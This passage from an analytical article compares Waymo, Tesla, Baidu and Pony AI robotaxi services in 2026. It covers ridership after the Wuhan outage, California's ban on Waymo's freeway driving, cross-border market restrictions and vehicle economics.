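| Tesla, cars without a safety driver | 39 (mid-May) | about 500 to 1,300 (late November) | 13 to 33 times as many |
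| Baidu, weekly driverless rides | 249,000 (Q1) | 77,000 (Q2) | −69% |
| Pony AI, robotaxis produced | 1,446 (March 25) | 2,768 (September 30) | +91% |

Waymo's weekly rides in California, its largest market, fell for most of the time that Chinese companies were waiting for permits, and grew after the freeze. They dropped from 330,400 in April to about 315,000 in June, averaged around 288,000 in July and August, and then rose 24% in September. Rides for the third quarter as a whole were 3% below the second quarter.

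The most likely cause of Waymo's slower growth was its own problem with freeways, which it stopped using in May and returned to gradually from late July. Growth had also started to slow in the first quarter, before the Wuhan outage.

Waymo opened few cities in those months, though it may have grown in other ways. It started service in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on September 1, raising its total from 10 metropolitan areas to 13. By then, Chinese cities had been issuing permits again for more than a month.

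Waymo pulled further ahead of Baidu. In its best week in March, Baidu's Apollo Go gave more than 350,000 rides, more than Waymo gave in California at its April peak. Baidu's average for the second quarter was less than 25% of Waymo's California rides in June. The Wuhan outage could explain much of this change. The gap may have narrowed since June.

The outage is a poor explanation for Tesla's growth. Tesla had made its factory plans long before the freeze, and in mid-May it already had 38 Cybercabs in a test fleet in Austin. It also had so few unsupervised cars in the spring that adding a few hundred multiplied the fleet. Much of the increase came in the autumn, after Cybercabs entered service.

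Baidu has no robotaxi service in the United States, so American riders could not have switched from Apollo Go to Waymo or Tesla. The outage could still have helped the American companies by making investors or foreign officials more willing to choose them, but no investor who lent to Waymo in the autumn is known to have cited the outage as a reason.

At least one Chinese operator, Pony AI, gained on Waymo in number of cars during 2026. Pony AI's fleet nearly doubled, while Waymo's seems to have grown slowly. Waymo's recall of its freeway software, filed after the May problems, covered 3,871 vehicles, and its fleet was still around 4,000 in October. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts it at 4,000 to 4,500, which would mean growth of at most 16%.

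Tesla also gained on Waymo, but mainly in Texas. For one week in October, its robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's did, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Nationally, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla.

### San Francisco and the freeways

Waymo had its own mass stoppage on December 20, 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco. Its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some also sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo said afterward that a surge in these requests delayed the responses, which left cars waiting at intersections.

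Waymo's stoppage was less serious than Apollo Go's in Wuhan. Most of the trouble was at intersections on city streets, where getting out of a stopped car is safer than on an elevated expressway. Waymo also resumed service the next day, while Apollo Go took about four months to carry passengers in Wuhan again. The causes probably differed too, because Waymo's cars could still contact its staff, while Apollo Go's apparently could not.

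In both stoppages, however, many cars that relied on remote help needed it at once. Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about 1,760 times a day. This is routine when requests are spread out, but if the connection failed during any busy hour, some cars would be left without help they would normally get.

Waymo's trouble on freeways lasted much longer. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It then recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, which it could correct without taking the cars back.

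Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July, but the problem recurred. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless rides and driverless tests on every freeway in the state, calling the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety."

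Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed how its cars perform. Reuters called the suspension a setback for a company pushing to expand (CNA, *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban*, 2026). Only five of Waymo's operating areas had freeway rides, but they included the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, its three largest.

Waymo's California rides in July and August were about 13% below April's peak, which gives a rough idea of how much another pause could reduce ridership. Even if the freeway pause caused the whole drop, it was much smaller than Apollo Go's 69%. The comparison favors Waymo, because a freeway pause leaves its city service running, whereas Baidu lost all of its service in Wuhan.

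Tesla has had problems too, though on a smaller scale. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Cybercabs had eight crashes in the two months after their launch. Four happened during driverless service, while the Cybercab was moving at about 8 kilometers per hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds in tests with a driver.

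The federal road-safety agency has also sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company certified that a car without manual controls meets safety standards. Tesla had until October 30 to answer.

The Cybercab's lack of controls could make an outage like Wuhan's harder to clear. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders on December 3 that staff currently move stuck Cybercabs remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). They could not do that if the cars lost their connection, and a police officer could not drive the cars away either. Tesla would probably have to tow them.

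### A national freeze and an order against one company

The DMV's order bans only Waymo, and only from one kind of road. Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo can still add cars and serve city streets, and Tesla and other companies can continue as before.

China's response was broader. Wuhan's authorities dealt only with Baidu, as California did with Waymo, but Baidu's whole service there stopped. The reported national freeze then held back Baidu's competitors too. The government never published the terms of the freeze, so companies such as WeRide had no official list of what they had to do to expand again.

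California was not completely open either, since the public learned of the ban six days after it took effect, from a report in the *San Francisco Business Times*. But the DMV then confirmed the order and gave its reasons.

The American approach is clearly better for competitors, but less clearly so for the public. California had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents on May 18, and the company had made corrections, yet its cars entered an active work zone again less than six months later. The order also doesn't establish whether other companies' cars handle road works any better, whereas China's inspections covered every operator.

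American permits can also cover many more vehicles than Chinese ones. On August 21, Tesla received a Nevada permit for up to 5,000 robotaxis, about as many as Pony AI and WeRide had worldwide in the autumn. A permit of that size lets a company grow quickly, but it gives officials fewer chances than China's city-by-city permits to check the service before a fault can affect a large fleet.

### Why the companies seldom meet

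Chinese and American robotaxis rarely compete for the same passengers, because each country's market is largely closed to the other. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against selling connected cars with automated driving software from companies linked to China. The software ban starts with 2027 model-year cars, and restrictions on communications hardware follow later. The department was concerned that a foreign government could use such systems to collect data or interfere with vehicles.

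The rule does not remove every Chinese part from American robotaxis. Waymo's newest model, the Ojai, starts as a van built by Zeekr, a Geely brand. Waymo adds its own computers, sensors and driving software. Geely supplies vehicles to the largest American robotaxi company while Caocao, its ride-hailing arm, prepares a competing robotaxi for China.

No foreign company runs a robotaxi service in China. Tesla comes closest, with a Shanghai factory that can build more than 950,000 cars a year, but it sells those cars to drivers. A foreign robotaxi operator would face strict Chinese rules on mapping and driving data.

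Herger lists ten countries where Waymo plans to expand: Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, England, France, Germany, Spain, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Chinese companies already carry passengers, test cars or hold permits in five of them. The overlap will probably be largest in Europe, where Baidu, Pony AI, WeRide and Momenta all have projects.

London is likely to provide one of the first direct comparisons between Baidu and Waymo. Baidu is testing there with safety drivers, and Waymo plans to expand there. If both open to the public, they will face the same streets, regulators and competing taxi fares, so researchers will be able to compare their waiting times, prices and crashes without adjusting for the differences between Wuhan and San Francisco.

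The Gulf is different because Waymo does not list it as a market. Baidu and WeRide already run driverless cars there, so for now they compete mainly with each other and with ordinary taxis. This gives them time to build a service in a market with high fares, but it also makes success there weaker evidence that they can beat Waymo.

Tesla is further from competing abroad. Its driver-assistance system is available in nine European Union countries, but the driver must supervise it. Tesla operates robotaxi services only in the United States.

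### Cheap cars, high fares and large loans

Chinese companies do not have a clear cost advantage over Tesla. The Cybercab's price of $29,990 is almost the same as the cost Baidu quoted for its RT6 and slightly below Pony AI's target for mid-2027.

These figures aren't directly comparable because Baidu and Pony AI give what a vehicle costs the operator, while Tesla gives what a buyer pays, and Tesla could be selling at a loss. The Cybercab also has only two seats. *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026) reports that buyers must also pay $299 a month for a subscription, with the first month included. Over five years, the subscription adds about $17,600, bringing the total to roughly $47,600 before electricity, insurance and repairs. Musk expected to sell only "a few" in December.

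Waymo does not publish what its cars cost, but they carry more sensors than a Cybercab and are very likely more expensive. American fares can pay for a much more expensive car. In 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20. At 24 rides a day, a car would take in up to $480, almost ten times the 338 yuan ($50) that Pony AI's Shenzhen cars averaged per day in February.

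If a Waymo car cost $150,000, its revenue would match its purchase price in 313 days. A Pony AI car costing 230,000 yuan would take 680 days at the Shenzhen revenue rate. Neither calculation subtracts running costs, which are higher in the United States, so Waymo's real advantage is smaller.

A cheap car helps most when both companies charge the same fares. Suppose a Chinese robotaxi in London costs $34,000, an American one costs $100,000, and both last five years. The Chinese car would cost about $19 a day and the American one $55. The $36 saving is useful, but it is less than the fares from two $20 rides. The American operator could make up the difference if shorter waits or a better-known app brought each car two more rides a day.

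The American companies also have far more money. Waymo plans to use some of the $5 billion it borrowed in the autumn to reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). That loan was about twice the combined market value of Pony AI and WeRide at the end of November. Tesla spent $4.7 billion on factories and equipment in the third quarter, four times Pony AI's total cash and debt investments.

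At Pony AI's target price, the 16,000 cars that Waymo wants to add would cost about $550 million. A Chinese company with $5 billion could in theory buy a much larger fleet than Waymo, but none of the robotaxi specialists can raise money on that scale at their current share prices.

Waymo's plan to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which Stumpf reports citing Semafor, is far from certain to succeed. Reaching that target from mid-October meant adding around 55 cars a day, more than six times Pony AI's pace in the third quarter. The freeway pause came less than a month later, and Waymo's California cars were already driving almost half their miles without a passenger.
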